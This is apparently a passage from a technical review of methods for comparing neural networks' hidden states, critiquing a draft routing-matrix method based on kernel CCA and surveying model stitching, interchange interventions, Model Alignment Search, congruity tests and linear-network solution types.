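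Renshaw-Whitman also uses the singular values of R, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the directions the encoder writes and those the decoder reads. An angle of 0° means the two sets share a direction, and 90° means a direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

### Network 3 without regularisation

Network 3 has the hidden state (3a, b) and outputs a. The two input properties are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the hidden units have variances of 9 and 1, and their covariances with the matching properties are 3 and 1. Whitening divides the shape unit's values by 3, which makes E the identity matrix, so both encoder strengths are 1. The decoder has a single mode, which reads shape with a strength of 1.

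If we take shape and colour as the encoder modes, R is the column (1, 0), which correctly shows that only shape reaches the output. But the identity matrix has the same strength in every direction, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as the modes. With two directions at 45° to shape and colour, R becomes (0.71, 0.71). The same network therefore has infinitely many routing matrices, and the method has no rule for choosing the informative one.

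The draft calls a more general version of this problem the "isometry obstruction". If we allow every function of the hidden state, each function g exactly matches a function of the input, g(ψ(x)), so every encoder strength is 1, whatever the encoder does. To fix this, Renshaw-Whitman uses a kernel that allows fewer functions. Network 3 shows that this isn't enough, since even weighted sums give strengths of 1 when the encoder is linear. The draft later acknowledges part of this, noting that canonical correlations generally don't change when one layer's hidden state is a fixed function of the previous layer's.

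Bach and Jordan showed in *Kernel Independent Component Analysis* (2002) that, on a finite sample of distinct data points, kernel CCA with a Gaussian kernel and no regularisation always finds a correlation of 1, even between unrelated variables. The kernel is flexible enough for a function of each variable to single out the same observation, which makes the two functions perfectly correlated on the sample.

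Strengths of 1 also make the hidden layer unnecessary for most of the analysis. Suppose that ED equals the whitened input-output table. The table's value for modes j and k is then σⱼRⱼₖτₖ. If σⱼ is 1, once we have chosen the encoder modes, we can work out R from the inputs and outputs alone. The hidden state then matters only through the information it keeps. Networks 1, 2 and 3, all with output a, have the same possible routing matrices, even though Network 2's units mix shape and colour.

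### Network 3 with regularisation

In practice, researchers regularise kernel CCA by adding a constant λ to the variances before whitening, which penalises functions that rely on small variations. Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton (2007), in *Statistical Consistency of Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis*, give the regularised calculation. For Network 3 with λ = 1, the strengths are:

- Shape, encoder: 3/(√(1 + 1) × √(9 + 1)) = 0.67
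- Colour, encoder: 1/(√(1 + 1) × √(1 + 1)) = 0.50
- Shape, decoder: 3/(√(9 + 1) × √(1 + 1)) = 0.67

The encoder strengths now differ, so the modes are unique except for their signs, and R is (1, 0). The route through shape contributes 0.67 × 1 × 0.67 = 0.45, and the route through colour contributes nothing.

But regularisation makes the strengths depend on the size of the units' responses. A linear readout can recover shape and colour perfectly from Network 3, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.50 reflects only response size. Multiplying all the hidden states by 10 would raise the strengths to 0.71 and 0.70 without adding any information. In Network 1, whose units respond equally strongly, both strengths are 0.50 and the modes are arbitrary again.

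The sum over routes also stops being exact. Directly regularising the covariance between input and output gives 0.50 for shape, compared with 0.45 through the hidden state. Renshaw-Whitman notes that the two agree only as λ approaches zero, where Network 3's strengths return to 1. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that the estimated functions converge to the true ones if λ shrinks towards zero more slowly than n^(−1/3), where n is the number of samples, but their proof assumes conditions that can fail when one variable is a copy of the other. They point out that any function solves the problem in that case.

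The draft's formula for computing strengths from tables of similarities between inputs is also wrong, because it omits a constraint that Fukumizu and colleagues include. With the matching amount of regularisation, the formula gives Network 3 "correlations" of 8.05 and 2 instead of 0.67 and 0.50. The draft's experiments are in a separate notebook, which may not contain the mistake.

### Comparing two systems at three levels

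To compare two systems with the same kinds of input and output, Renshaw-Whitman proposes three steps:

- Spectral comparison checks whether their encoder strengths match and whether their decoder strengths match.
- Mode alignment checks whether the modes pick out the same features. The tables P_X and P_Y hold the dot products between the two systems' input directions and between their output directions. If the modes match, both tables are close to the identity matrix.
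- Routing comparison rewrites one system's routing matrix in terms of the other's modes and checks whether R₁ ≈ P_X R₂ P_Yᵀ. The draft puts the transpose on P_X instead of P_Y, which works in general only if the modes already match.

CKA depends on which features two networks share as well as on their spectra, although the draft places it at the spectral level. Networks 1 and 4, for example, have the same variance in every direction but a CKA of only 0.5. CKA can't compare networks at the routing level because it doesn't use their outputs.

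The table gives the method's results, with λ = 1, for Network 3 with either shape or colour as its output, and for a mirror-image network that triples colour instead of shape.

| | (3a, b), outputs shape | (3a, b), outputs colour | (a, 3b), outputs colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder strengths | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| Strongest encoder mode | Shape | Shape | Colour |
| Decoder strength | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
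| Routing matrix R | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Principal angle | 0° | 0° | 0° |

The routing matrix R distinguishes the two versions of Network 3, which have identical hidden states, but the principal angles do not. The draft recommends comparing these angles because they are more robust than the individual entries of R. However, a decoder can use only directions along which the hidden state varies, so all the angles are 0° if the kernels capture everything the encoder does and we keep every encoder mode. The angles become informative only when we discard modes, and then they depend on the cut-off. For example, if we kept only the strongest encoder mode, the angle for the version that outputs colour would rise to 90°.

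Renshaw-Whitman also suggests measuring the angle between the columns of two systems' routing matrices when the systems have the same input modes. This comparison does work for the two versions of Network 3, where the angle is 90°.

Two networks can have the same strengths σ and τ and the same routing matrix R but compute different functions. Network 3 with output shape and its mirror image with output colour are an example. The draft's summary is therefore wrong to say that two computations agree on σ, τ and R only if they differ by a change of hidden coordinates. The theorem avoids this error because it also includes the input and output directions, uⱼ and vₖ, which are missing when only the strengths and the routing matrix are published.

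### Swapping the output for another behaviour

The output Y can be the network's full output or any score computed from it. The encoder modes don't depend on Y, so we can compute them once and reuse them for each new behaviour. For example, if a network outputs both shape and colour, we can score the two separately and get a routing matrix for each. If the columns of the two matrices point in similar directions, the two behaviours use similar parts of the hidden state.

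If the kernels are flexible enough, the whitened tables for successive steps can be multiplied together. For example, multiplying the table from input to output by the table from output to score gives the table from input to score. Renshaw-Whitman imagines separate routing matrices for a language model's next-word prediction, truthfulness and toxicity, but presents this as an untested illustration.

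The routing matrix shows what the network uses only if the score comes from the network's output. If the score came from a truthfulness probe on the hidden state, which is a decoder the researcher chose, the matrix would describe what the probe reads.

We can also replace Y with another network's output. Suppose one network's hidden state keeps only shape, and another network outputs colour. The input predicts the second network's output perfectly, but the first network's hidden state doesn't predict it at all. Renshaw-Whitman calls this loss the encoder gap. No map between the two networks' hidden states can close it, because the first network's hidden state doesn't contain the colour.

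### Which changes leave the routing matrix the same?

According to the draft's summary, the routing matrix stays the same under any invertible linear map of the hidden units, because the next layer's weights can compensate. But the proof covers only maps that preserve the kernel. For a kernel that depends only on distance, these are rotations, reflections and shifts.

Networks 1 and 3 show why this matters, since they differ by tripling one unit, which is an invertible linear map. Without regularisation, all their strengths are 1 and they have the same possible routing matrices, as the summary claims. With λ = 1, Network 1's encoder strengths are 0.50 and 0.50, while Network 3's are 0.67 and 0.50. The broader invariance depends on exact whitening when the kernel is the dot product, but exact whitening also makes a linear encoder's strengths uninformative.

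It isn't clear that the broader invariance is desirable for language models. *Fruit of Preterition*, an earlier note on the author's website, argues that any invertible transformation of a transformer's residual stream leaves its behaviour unchanged if the weights change to match. But many transformers, including those described by Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, divide each token's hidden state by its root-mean-square size before each attention and feed-forward step. Rotation doesn't affect that size, but stretching one direction changes it by a different factor for different hidden states, which fixed weights can't undo. The narrower invariance that Renshaw-Whitman proved therefore fits these models better.

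The claim in the draft's abstract that "information-routing strengths can only decay with depth" has a similar problem. The relevant theorem is about covariances before whitening, not the strengths σ and τ, and it guarantees decay only if the layer meets an extra condition. Without that condition, the covariances can grow. For example, a layer that turned Network 1's hidden states into Network 3's would raise the singular values of C_XH from 1 and 1 to 3 and 1.

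### Duplicate and correlated units

Some differences in routing don't affect recorded activity. Suppose a network has three hidden units with values (a, b, b) and outputs the colour, b. Its decoder might read the second unit, the third unit or their average, or compute three times the second minus twice the third. All these decoders give the same output for every drawing, so we can't determine which one the network has from any statistic of the inputs, hidden states and outputs.

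The routing matrix does not distinguish between the two copies. With λ = 1, its colour mode weights them equally and has an encoder strength of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a single copy. The decoders give different outputs only when the second and third units have different values, which does not happen for any of the four drawings. A researcher would have to change one copy directly, or inspect the decoder's weights or sensitivities, to find out which unit the decoder uses.

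Independent noise in each unit would help show which unit the decoder reads. If it read only the second unit, the output would vary with that unit's noise and not with the third unit's. Random fluctuations in brain recordings can be useful partly for this reason, though neurons often share some of their noise. Most artificial networks add no noise when they run.

The regularisation that makes the encoder modes unique causes a different problem when units are correlated but not identical, because it can make a network seem to use information that is only present. Suppose a loan-scoring network has one unit for income and one for postcode, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Its decoder outputs income and ignores the postcode. Without regularisation, the decoder mode gives weight only to income. With λ = 1, it weights income and postcode in the ratio 0.40 to 0.24, so the network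 wrongly seems to use the postcode. Reducing λ to 0.1 changes the ratio to 0.81 to 0.14, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

### Toy examples and sample sizes

The draft has three kinds of worked example for comparing networks and algorithms, but its text gives no numerical results for any of them. One example compares two linear networks, one with eight hidden units and the other with four, that have five inputs and three outputs and compute nearly the same function. The draft describes the wider network as having a "rank-8 hidden state", where rank is the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. But all eight units are weighted sums of the same five inputs, so the rank is at most five. Without regularisation, both networks have strengths of 1 and principal angles of 0°. The wider network has up to one more encoder mode, which the output doesn't need.

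In another example, Renshaw-Whitman trained two small ReLU networks to compute sin(x₁) + ½ cos(2x₂) + 0.3 sin(3x₃), one with 32 hidden units and the other with eight. The comparison used Gaussian kernels and 400 test inputs. In the draft, Renshaw-Whitman predicts that the wider network's strengths will fall off more slowly and that its routing matrix will be closer to diagonal, with each encoder mode connected mainly to one decoder mode, and reports that the results in the companion notebook confirm this. With only one network of each width, though, the difference could come from the random starting weights.

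The most ambitious example compares two machines that add 1 to a binary number. One scans from the right, flipping digits until it has flipped a 0. The other marks the rightmost 0 in one pass and flips the digits in a second. The draft predicts that the two-pass machine's state will correlate strongly with the input and weakly with the output during the first pass, and the reverse during the second. It concludes that "the routing matrix distinguishes algorithms, not just functions".

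That prediction needs more support, because the hidden state here includes the machine's internal state, its position and everything on its tape. The machine is deterministic, so these fix the final answer from the start, and a sufficiently flexible readout could predict the output perfectly even during the first pass. Weak correlations would have to come from a limited kernel, regularisation or counting only the digits written so far. The draft also leaves open how to compare algorithms that take different numbers of steps.

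Estimating the modes takes a lot of data. By Renshaw-Whitman's rule, resolving the top k modes requires far more than k²/gap² samples, where the gap is the difference between neighbouring strengths. Strengths lie between 0 and 1, so the smallest gap among the top k modes is at most 1/k, and the number of samples must be much larger than k⁴. This is far more than 10,000 samples for 10 modes and far more than 100 million for 100. A set of 400 samples could resolve at most four modes. Broader properties, such as whether R divides into separate blocks, are easier to estimate than its individual entries.

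### Skip connections and language models

The routing matrix omits signals that bypass the chosen hidden state. Renshaw-Whitman suggests measuring the bypass as the difference between the whitened input-output table and ED. But in Network 4's multiplication example, the difference is 1 even though no signal bypasses the hidden state, so a large difference could also mean that the kernel is too simple.

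Skip connections break the method's main assumption when the cut goes through a single transformer block, but not when it goes through the whole residual stream at every token position, because that cut captures all the information passed to later layers. Qasim and colleagues proved that the residual stream at any one layer determines the model's next-word probabilities. They also transferred the residual stream between runs on different tasks in six language models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and the patched and original output probabilities were identical at every layer. The last token's hidden state alone isn't enough, because later layers can still retrieve information from earlier tokens.

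The complete cut is very large. Gemma 3 4B, one of the tested models, uses 2,560 numbers per token, so the hidden state for a 1,000-token prompt contains 2.56 million numbers. The kernel would also have to compare prompts of different lengths, and the choice of kernel would affect every strength and route. Whether the method's modes would correspond to meaningful features in a language model is "an open empirical question", according to the draft.

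## Can interventions show which parts of a hidden state are used?

Changing a hidden state directly and observing the output is useful well beyond the case of duplicated units, because hidden states often contain far more information than the network or brain uses.

### Decodable is not the same as used

*Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) mapped where in the human visual system decodable information also predicts behaviour. The researchers scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures of objects. They then trained a linear classifier on each small neighbourhood of voxels to separate animate objects from inanimate ones. Other people sorted the same pictures into these two categories as fast as they could. If the brain's decision relies on the same signal as the classifier, people should be quickest with pictures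 whose brain activity lies far from the classifier's boundary.

In the first of two experiments, the classifier worked at 11,745 voxels, but an object's distance from the classifier's boundary predicted reaction times at only 6,410, and only for animate objects. Classifiers could also tell humans from animals at 4,863 voxels, but distance from their boundaries did not predict reaction times at any voxel.

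In *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with 60 photographs of scenes. They could decode whether a scene was man-made or natural from three visual regions, but distances predicted response times in only two of them. The exception was the parahippocampal place area, which is known for responding to scenes.

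Both results are correlations. A region's activity can correlate with reaction times without causing them, and noisy scans can hide a real link, so neither study proves that any region holds information the brain doesn't use.

To test whether a language model uses a property encoded in its hidden states, Elazar and colleagues (2021) trained a probe, a simple readout, to find the direction that encodes the property. They then removed that direction and measured how much the model's performance changed, as described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this work, a probe's accuracy didn't necessarily track how much the model's performance depended on the information. It also cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found that models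 can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks language models whether one thing causes another, then asks the reverse, and compares each yes-or-no answer with the output of a linear probe on the hidden states from the same run. The hidden states can encode the direction of causation even when the answers, which should depend on it, fail to express it.

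### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching, which Almudévar and Ortega used to score functional similarity, for image networks, according to *NinaXander* (2026). To stitch network f into network g:

1. Freeze the weights of both networks. Cut f after layer i and g after layer j.
2. Put a small connecting layer T between the first half of f and the second half of g. The stitched network is g₍>ⱼ₎ ∘ T ∘ f₍≤ᵢ₎.
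3. Train only T, using either the correct answers or g's own outputs as the target.
4. Measure the stitched network's accuracy on new inputs and divide it by g's original accuracy.

Pairs of image networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights often pass this test. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that a single affine layer joined many such pairs without a significant loss. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites Bansal and colleagues (2021) for the same result when one network was trained with labels and the other without.

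A successful stitch shows that f's hidden state contains enough information, in a form the connector can convert, for g's decoder to answer correctly. In effect, it measures usable information, with the connector and g's decoder together as the readout. It doesn't show that f itself uses that information, because the stitch could draw on something f's own decoder ignores, such as an applicant's postcode.

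Failure is harder to interpret because the connector may be too simple or its training may have gone badly. Klabunde and colleagues list this training as a source of instability. A more expressive connector doesn't always help. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a small nonlinear network generally did better than a linear layer, but a more expressive connector often did worse than the small network.

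### When the connector does the work

The four small networks show how a stitch can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose Network 1, with hidden state (a, b), reads colour from its second unit. Network 4, with hidden state (a, ab), gets colour by multiplying its two units.

An affine connector from Network 1 to Network 4 can get all four drawings right. It sets the first unit to 1 and the second to b, so their product is b. But both red drawings then produce the state (1, 1), which Network 4 normally has only for the red circle, and both blue drawings produce the blue circle's state. The connector produces one of Network 4's usual hidden states for each answer and none of the others. From Network 4 to Network 1, no affine connector gets more than three of the four drawings right.

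Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched late layers of small image networks into much earlier layers of others and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the connectors were producing states different from those the receiving layers normally receive, but which led to similar results.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together image classifiers with very different biases, and models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data. Even clustered random noise, not produced by any network, worked as the input to the second half of an image classifier. This can work if each cluster corresponds to a class, because the connector then only has to send each cluster to some state that the classifier labels correctly.

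These experiments show that a successful stitch does not imply that the hidden states are similar. A successful stitch still shows that the hidden states contain the information needed for the task, because noise with one cluster per class does contain the information needed to identify the class.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts two ways to train the connector. Task loss matching trains it to get the right answers, while direct matching trains it to map f's hidden states to g's own hidden states for the same inputs. Direct matching removes the trick in the small example. The best affine prediction of (a, ab) from (a, b) is (a, 0), so Network 4's decoder multiplies a by 0 and returns 0 for every drawing.

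Another response concerns invariances, which are changes to an input that don't affect a network. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts that networks relying on different cues can be stitched together, but argues that this happens because the standard method doesn't account for invariances. For example, a husky detector that relies on ears is unaffected by changes to the snow, but stitching it to one that relies on snow may still succeed when tested on ordinary photographs. The paper proposes requiring compatibility backwards as well as forwards.

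### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Stitching replaces a whole hidden state. An interchange intervention replaces only part of it, which makes it possible to ask what that part does:

1. Run the network on a recipient input and on a donor input.
2. Copy one part of the donor's hidden state into the recipient's.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its output with a prediction.

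A causal abstraction is a simpler algorithm whose variables are supposed to correspond to parts of the hidden state. If the correspondence is right, swapping a part of the hidden state has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the output predicted by the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm keeps shape and colour as separate variables and outputs colour. The recipient is a red circle and the donor is a blue square. Replacing the recipient's shape with the donor's should leave the output red. In Network 1, replacing the first unit's value with the donor's gives the state (−1, 1), and the decoder still outputs red. In Network 4, the same swap also gives (−1, 1), but the product is now −1, so the output turns blue. Network 4's first unit encodes shape perfectly, but changing it changes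 the output, so it doesn't function as the algorithm's shape variable.

Variables often spread across many units, as in Network 2, where each unit mixes shape and colour. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a rotation Q that gathers each variable into its own coordinates, makes the swap there and rotates back:

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D) Q h_recipient + D Q h_donor]

Here I is the identity matrix and D keeps only the coordinates for the variable in question.

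A match between an algorithm and a network is informative only if the alignment between them is fairly simple. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear alignment can match any algorithm to any network.

### Model Alignment Search

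Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to swaps between networks. Model Alignment Search (MAS) learns one rotation per network, with an overall scaling factor, so that the first k coordinates hold the activity that matters for behaviour and the remaining coordinates hold everything else. To transfer activity from network 2 to network 1, it computes

h_new = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D) Q₁h₁ + D Q₂h₂]

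Network 1 then continues from h_new, and the transfer succeeds if network 1 behaves as network 2's activity should make it behave. Training includes transfers in both directions and swaps within each network. The swaps within each network encourage the rotations to separate used from unused activity. The final score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

The small networks show why this is stricter than ordinary stitching. The affine connector from Network 1 to Network 4 worked by discarding the shape, which a rotation can't do because it preserves all the information in the hidden states. When Network 4's colour decoder is applied to a rotated and rescaled copy of Network 1's hidden states, it gets exactly two of the four drawings right.

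Grant's main case study uses small networks that count. In the basic task, a network receives 1 to 20 objects, one symbol at a time, then a trigger symbol, and must give one response per object. In one variation, it must produce the remainder after dividing the count by 4, and in another, the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Most of the networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry a hidden state forward from symbol to symbol. Grant trained two of each kind to more than 99.99% accuracy.

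DAS could locate a single number variable in the GRUs for all three tasks. But MAS transferred numbers between tasks less well than it would have if the networks represented them the same way. This makes sense for the remainder task, where a network can treat 5 and 9 alike. So even when two networks each have a number variable, one may not be able to use the other's numbers.

GRUs trained on the basic task also served to compare MAS with the older methods:

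- MAS and DAS could reproduce the behaviour with as few as four dimensions. A stitch was nearly perfect with only two, probably because it could use activity that the first network ignores and needed just one workable state per response.
- RSA gave a low score to the first layers of GRUs that differed only in their random starting weights, although MAS transferred behaviour between them well. Much of this gap came from Spearman's correlation, since Pearson's raised the score almost to its maximum.
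- RSA and CKA rated GRUs and transformers as more similar than the MAS results would suggest. MAS transfer between them was poor because these transformers recompute the count from earlier symbols at every step, so replacing the hidden state at one step has little lasting effect.

The transformer comparison is the best evidence that MAS adds to RSA and CKA, because it shows a difference in how the networks use their hidden states over time, which those methods don't measure. Poor transfer at one step shows only that the transformer doesn't store the count in that hidden state for later use, so the transformer may still have the count.

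MAS also scales better to large comparisons, because n networks need only n rotations, whereas stitching every pair in both directions needs n(n − 1) connectors. In a test on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, activity transferred better between copies fine-tuned to be toxic than between toxic and non-toxic copies. But the non-toxic copies matched each other no better than they matched the toxic ones, so MAS is far from a reliable test for toxicity. Grant warns that MAS can't guarantee that the transferred coordinates exclude all irrelevant activity.

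### Equivalent interpretations

For most tasks, nobody has a candidate algorithm to test. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks run the same algorithm without first identifying it. In their terms, an interpretation is a description of how a network does a task, and an implementation is any network that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

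To allow for approximate equivalence, they take each implementation of either interpretation and find the nearest implementation of the other. The largest of these distances is d_interp. They then prove that the similarity of hidden states limits it from both sides:

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)

- d_repr is the error left after the best linear maps predict each network's hidden states from the other's.
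- κ₁ and κ₂ measure how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be.
- δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors in predicting the output linearly from each layer, and each layer from the output.
- Δ limits how much the two networks' outputs differ, and ω is the error from using hidden states to stand in for the full circuits.
- L limits how much the hidden states can change when the circuit changes slightly.

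The lower bound implies that a large difference between hidden states rules out close equivalence. The upper bound implies that similar hidden states guarantee equivalence only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small, which requires detailed interpretations. The interpretation "adds using an approximate Chinese remainder theorem" fits both the clock and pizza networks, so its κ would be large and the guarantee weak. The bounds also weaken when hidden states contain a lot of information that can't be recovered from the output, because δ₁ and δ₂ then grow.

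Sun and Toneva's practical test, called Congruity, makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the task. It then checks whether a network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of trials in which each network's own variant is closer, then

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

Networks with the same interpretation should have p₁ and p₂ near one half, which gives a score of 1. If each network's own variants are always closer, the score is 0. A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that both values are near one half, because the formula also gives 1 when p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.

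They first tested it on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected the broader similarity among the sorting algorithms.

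The second test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in their training, which could account for some of the gap. Sun and Toneva used circuits that other researchers had found to make the variants, so the method still requires the hard work of locating circuits.

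A third test compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, where grammar probably matters more than meaning.

### What an experiment can settle, and at what cost

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ask how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. Let D* be the information that each trial provides, on average, against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, under the best choice of experiments. If we accept a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim, any procedure that is sure to assert it when true needs at least

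ln(1/α) / D*

trials on average. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

The clearest example is a pair of small networks with noisy units. One is recurrent, so its units feed back into each other, and the other is a feed-forward chain. For every input, both have the same output probabilities at the delay when the response appears. Experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay therefore have a D* of zero and cannot distinguish the networks. But the networks differ in integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole, which one theory identifies with consciousness. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. For any chosen delay, every recurrent network provably has a feed-forward counterpart of this kind.

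Recording hidden units, without changing them, is enough to tell the twins apart. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches the same odds in about four trials.

Some pairs of networks can be told apart only by intervening. He et al. describe five-unit networks in which two units are hidden from the experimenter. However long the other three are recorded, the recordings depend on the hidden units' reliabilities only through their product. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 look the same as 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by directly setting the value of one hidden unit.

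Trained networks can also differ internally while performing about equally well. He et al. measured the smallest set of components that must be taken from a donor run for the output to follow the donor more than 90% of the time. In two training runs of the same language model, with accuracies of 99% and 97%, this set was a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in one network and five heads in the other.

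But small differences in these counts may mean little. In one recurrent network, the count fell from four units to three during training only because the best three-unit set crossed the 90% threshold. Near such a threshold, estimates based on 100 prompts led to false claims 38% of the time.

### Interventions can create unnatural states

An intervention shows how a network behaves in the altered state, but that may be a state that no input produces. In Network 1, swapping shape or colour always gives the state of another drawing. If none of the drawings were red squares, the same swap could create a state that never occurred in training.

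Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoders, shift hidden states away from their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. To show how others can mislead, they built a small ReLU circuit that recognises class A when its three units sum to a positive number. The third unit is never active for natural inputs. They added the average difference between class A and class B to a class B state. The output changed to A, but only because the third unit became active. The result seemed to confirm how the circuit recognises A, although it depended on a pathway that the circuit never uses for natural A inputs.

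Replacing a hidden state with an average carries a similar risk. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), which studies how vision-language models read diagrams, replaces certain hidden states with their average over the dataset to test whether the models use them. In Grant and colleagues' circuit, even the average of the class A states doesn't count as A. Performance could therefore drop partly because the average is unlike the states the model normally produces, and not only because information is lost.

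Grant and colleagues partly address this by training the alignment to keep altered states close to natural states with the same variable values. On artificial data, this reduced the shift, measured as a distance between distributions, from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. A smaller shift lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

Disabling a component can have little effect even if the component was important, because networks can compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that after researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads, later components make up for part of the loss.

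### Interventions in brains

Brains also compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song region disrupted singing immediately, while permanently damaging it caused only temporary problems. The sudden silencing probably disturbed other regions involved in singing, which could eventually work without the silenced one.

Combining interventions can resolve such ambiguities. Li and colleagues (2016) studied activity in the mouse motor cortex that predicts an upcoming movement. After they briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the animal had to respond. Each hemisphere could apparently maintain this activity and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

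Such experiments are rarely possible in people, and even in animals researchers can seldom set a chosen pattern across many neurons. Grant therefore designed a version of MAS for cases where one system can be recorded but not changed. It transfers activity from the recorded system into an artificial network and tests the resulting behaviour. For the reverse direction, it trains the transferred activity to resemble recorded states that already have the desired values.

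Grant tested this with two GRUs, treating one as if it were a brain, so training never used that network's responses to interventions. The method still transferred behaviour into it better than stitching did. However, checking the result required changing the network's hidden state, which is easy in a GRU but would take direct stimulation in a brain.

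## Can two networks score alike and compute differently?

Researchers usually compare networks without intervening on them. They compute a similarity score from the hidden states and take a high score as a sign that the networks work alike. The two copies of Network 1 with different decoders showed that this inference can fail, but that example is artificial. It doesn't show how much the hidden states can vary in networks that have learned a task.

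### One function, many hidden states

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full range of possibilities for the simplest networks with a hidden layer. These are two-layer linear networks, which have no nonlinearity, so two tables of weights describe them completely:

h = W₁x

ŷ = W₂h = W₂W₁x

The output ŷ depends only on the product W₂W₁. As in the argument for CCA's invariance, we can therefore insert any invertible matrix Q and its inverse between the layers:

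(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

The hidden state changes from h to Qh, but the output stays the same for every input. RSA and CKA scores usually change, unless Q only rotates the hidden states or rescales them uniformly.

Hidden states can differ even more when the task doesn't need everything in the input. Suppose a network only has to output the shape. Its hidden state could be (a, 10b), where a is the shape and b is the colour, with a readout weight of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. Its CKA is 0.01 with a network that holds and outputs only the shape, although the two give identical answers, and above 0.99 with a network that holds and outputs only the colour.

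Braun and colleagues illustrated this freedom with a task in which a network places 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solve the task and also make the table of hidden states look like an elephant when drawn as an image.

### Which solutions fix the similarities?

They sorted the solutions to a task into four types by what each keeps as small as possible, with size measured as the sum of squared entries. The similarities are the dot products between hidden states, which CKA also uses.

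| Type of solution | What it minimises, besides the training error | Does the task fix the similarities? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the whole map, W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden states plus the size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W₁ plus the size of W₂ | Yes |

General and least-squares solutions differ only in how they respond to input directions that never occur in the training data. A general solution may respond in any way, while a least-squares solution ignores them. Both allow almost any hidden states on the training data, including (a, 10b).

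The other two types penalise activity or weights that the task doesn't need. In the shape example, both remove the colour and leave hidden states that vary along a single direction. That direction is arbitrary, but rotating it doesn't change the dot products, so all networks of one type have the same table of similarities. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific and the others task-agnostic.

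The two task-specific types can still differ. In the hierarchy task, the similarities in a minimum representation-norm network reflected only the hierarchy, while those in a minimum weight-norm network also reflected how similar the inputs were. A task-specific table also doesn't completely identify the function. Networks that output a and −a have the same table, because changing the sign of the readout weights is enough to reverse every answer.

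### Why noise in the weights matters

Many hidden states work equally well, so Braun and colleagues looked for a practical advantage that might explain why a network would learn task-specific ones. They found that task-specific hidden states are more robust to noise, but only to one kind.

Noise in the input passes through both layers, so its effect depends only on their product. If the noise in each input has variance σ², the expected loss rises by

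(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖²

The networks with hidden states (a, 10b) and a have the same product of weight matrices, so input noise affects their outputs equally. Robustness to input noise therefore favours least-squares solutions, which barely constrain the hidden states.

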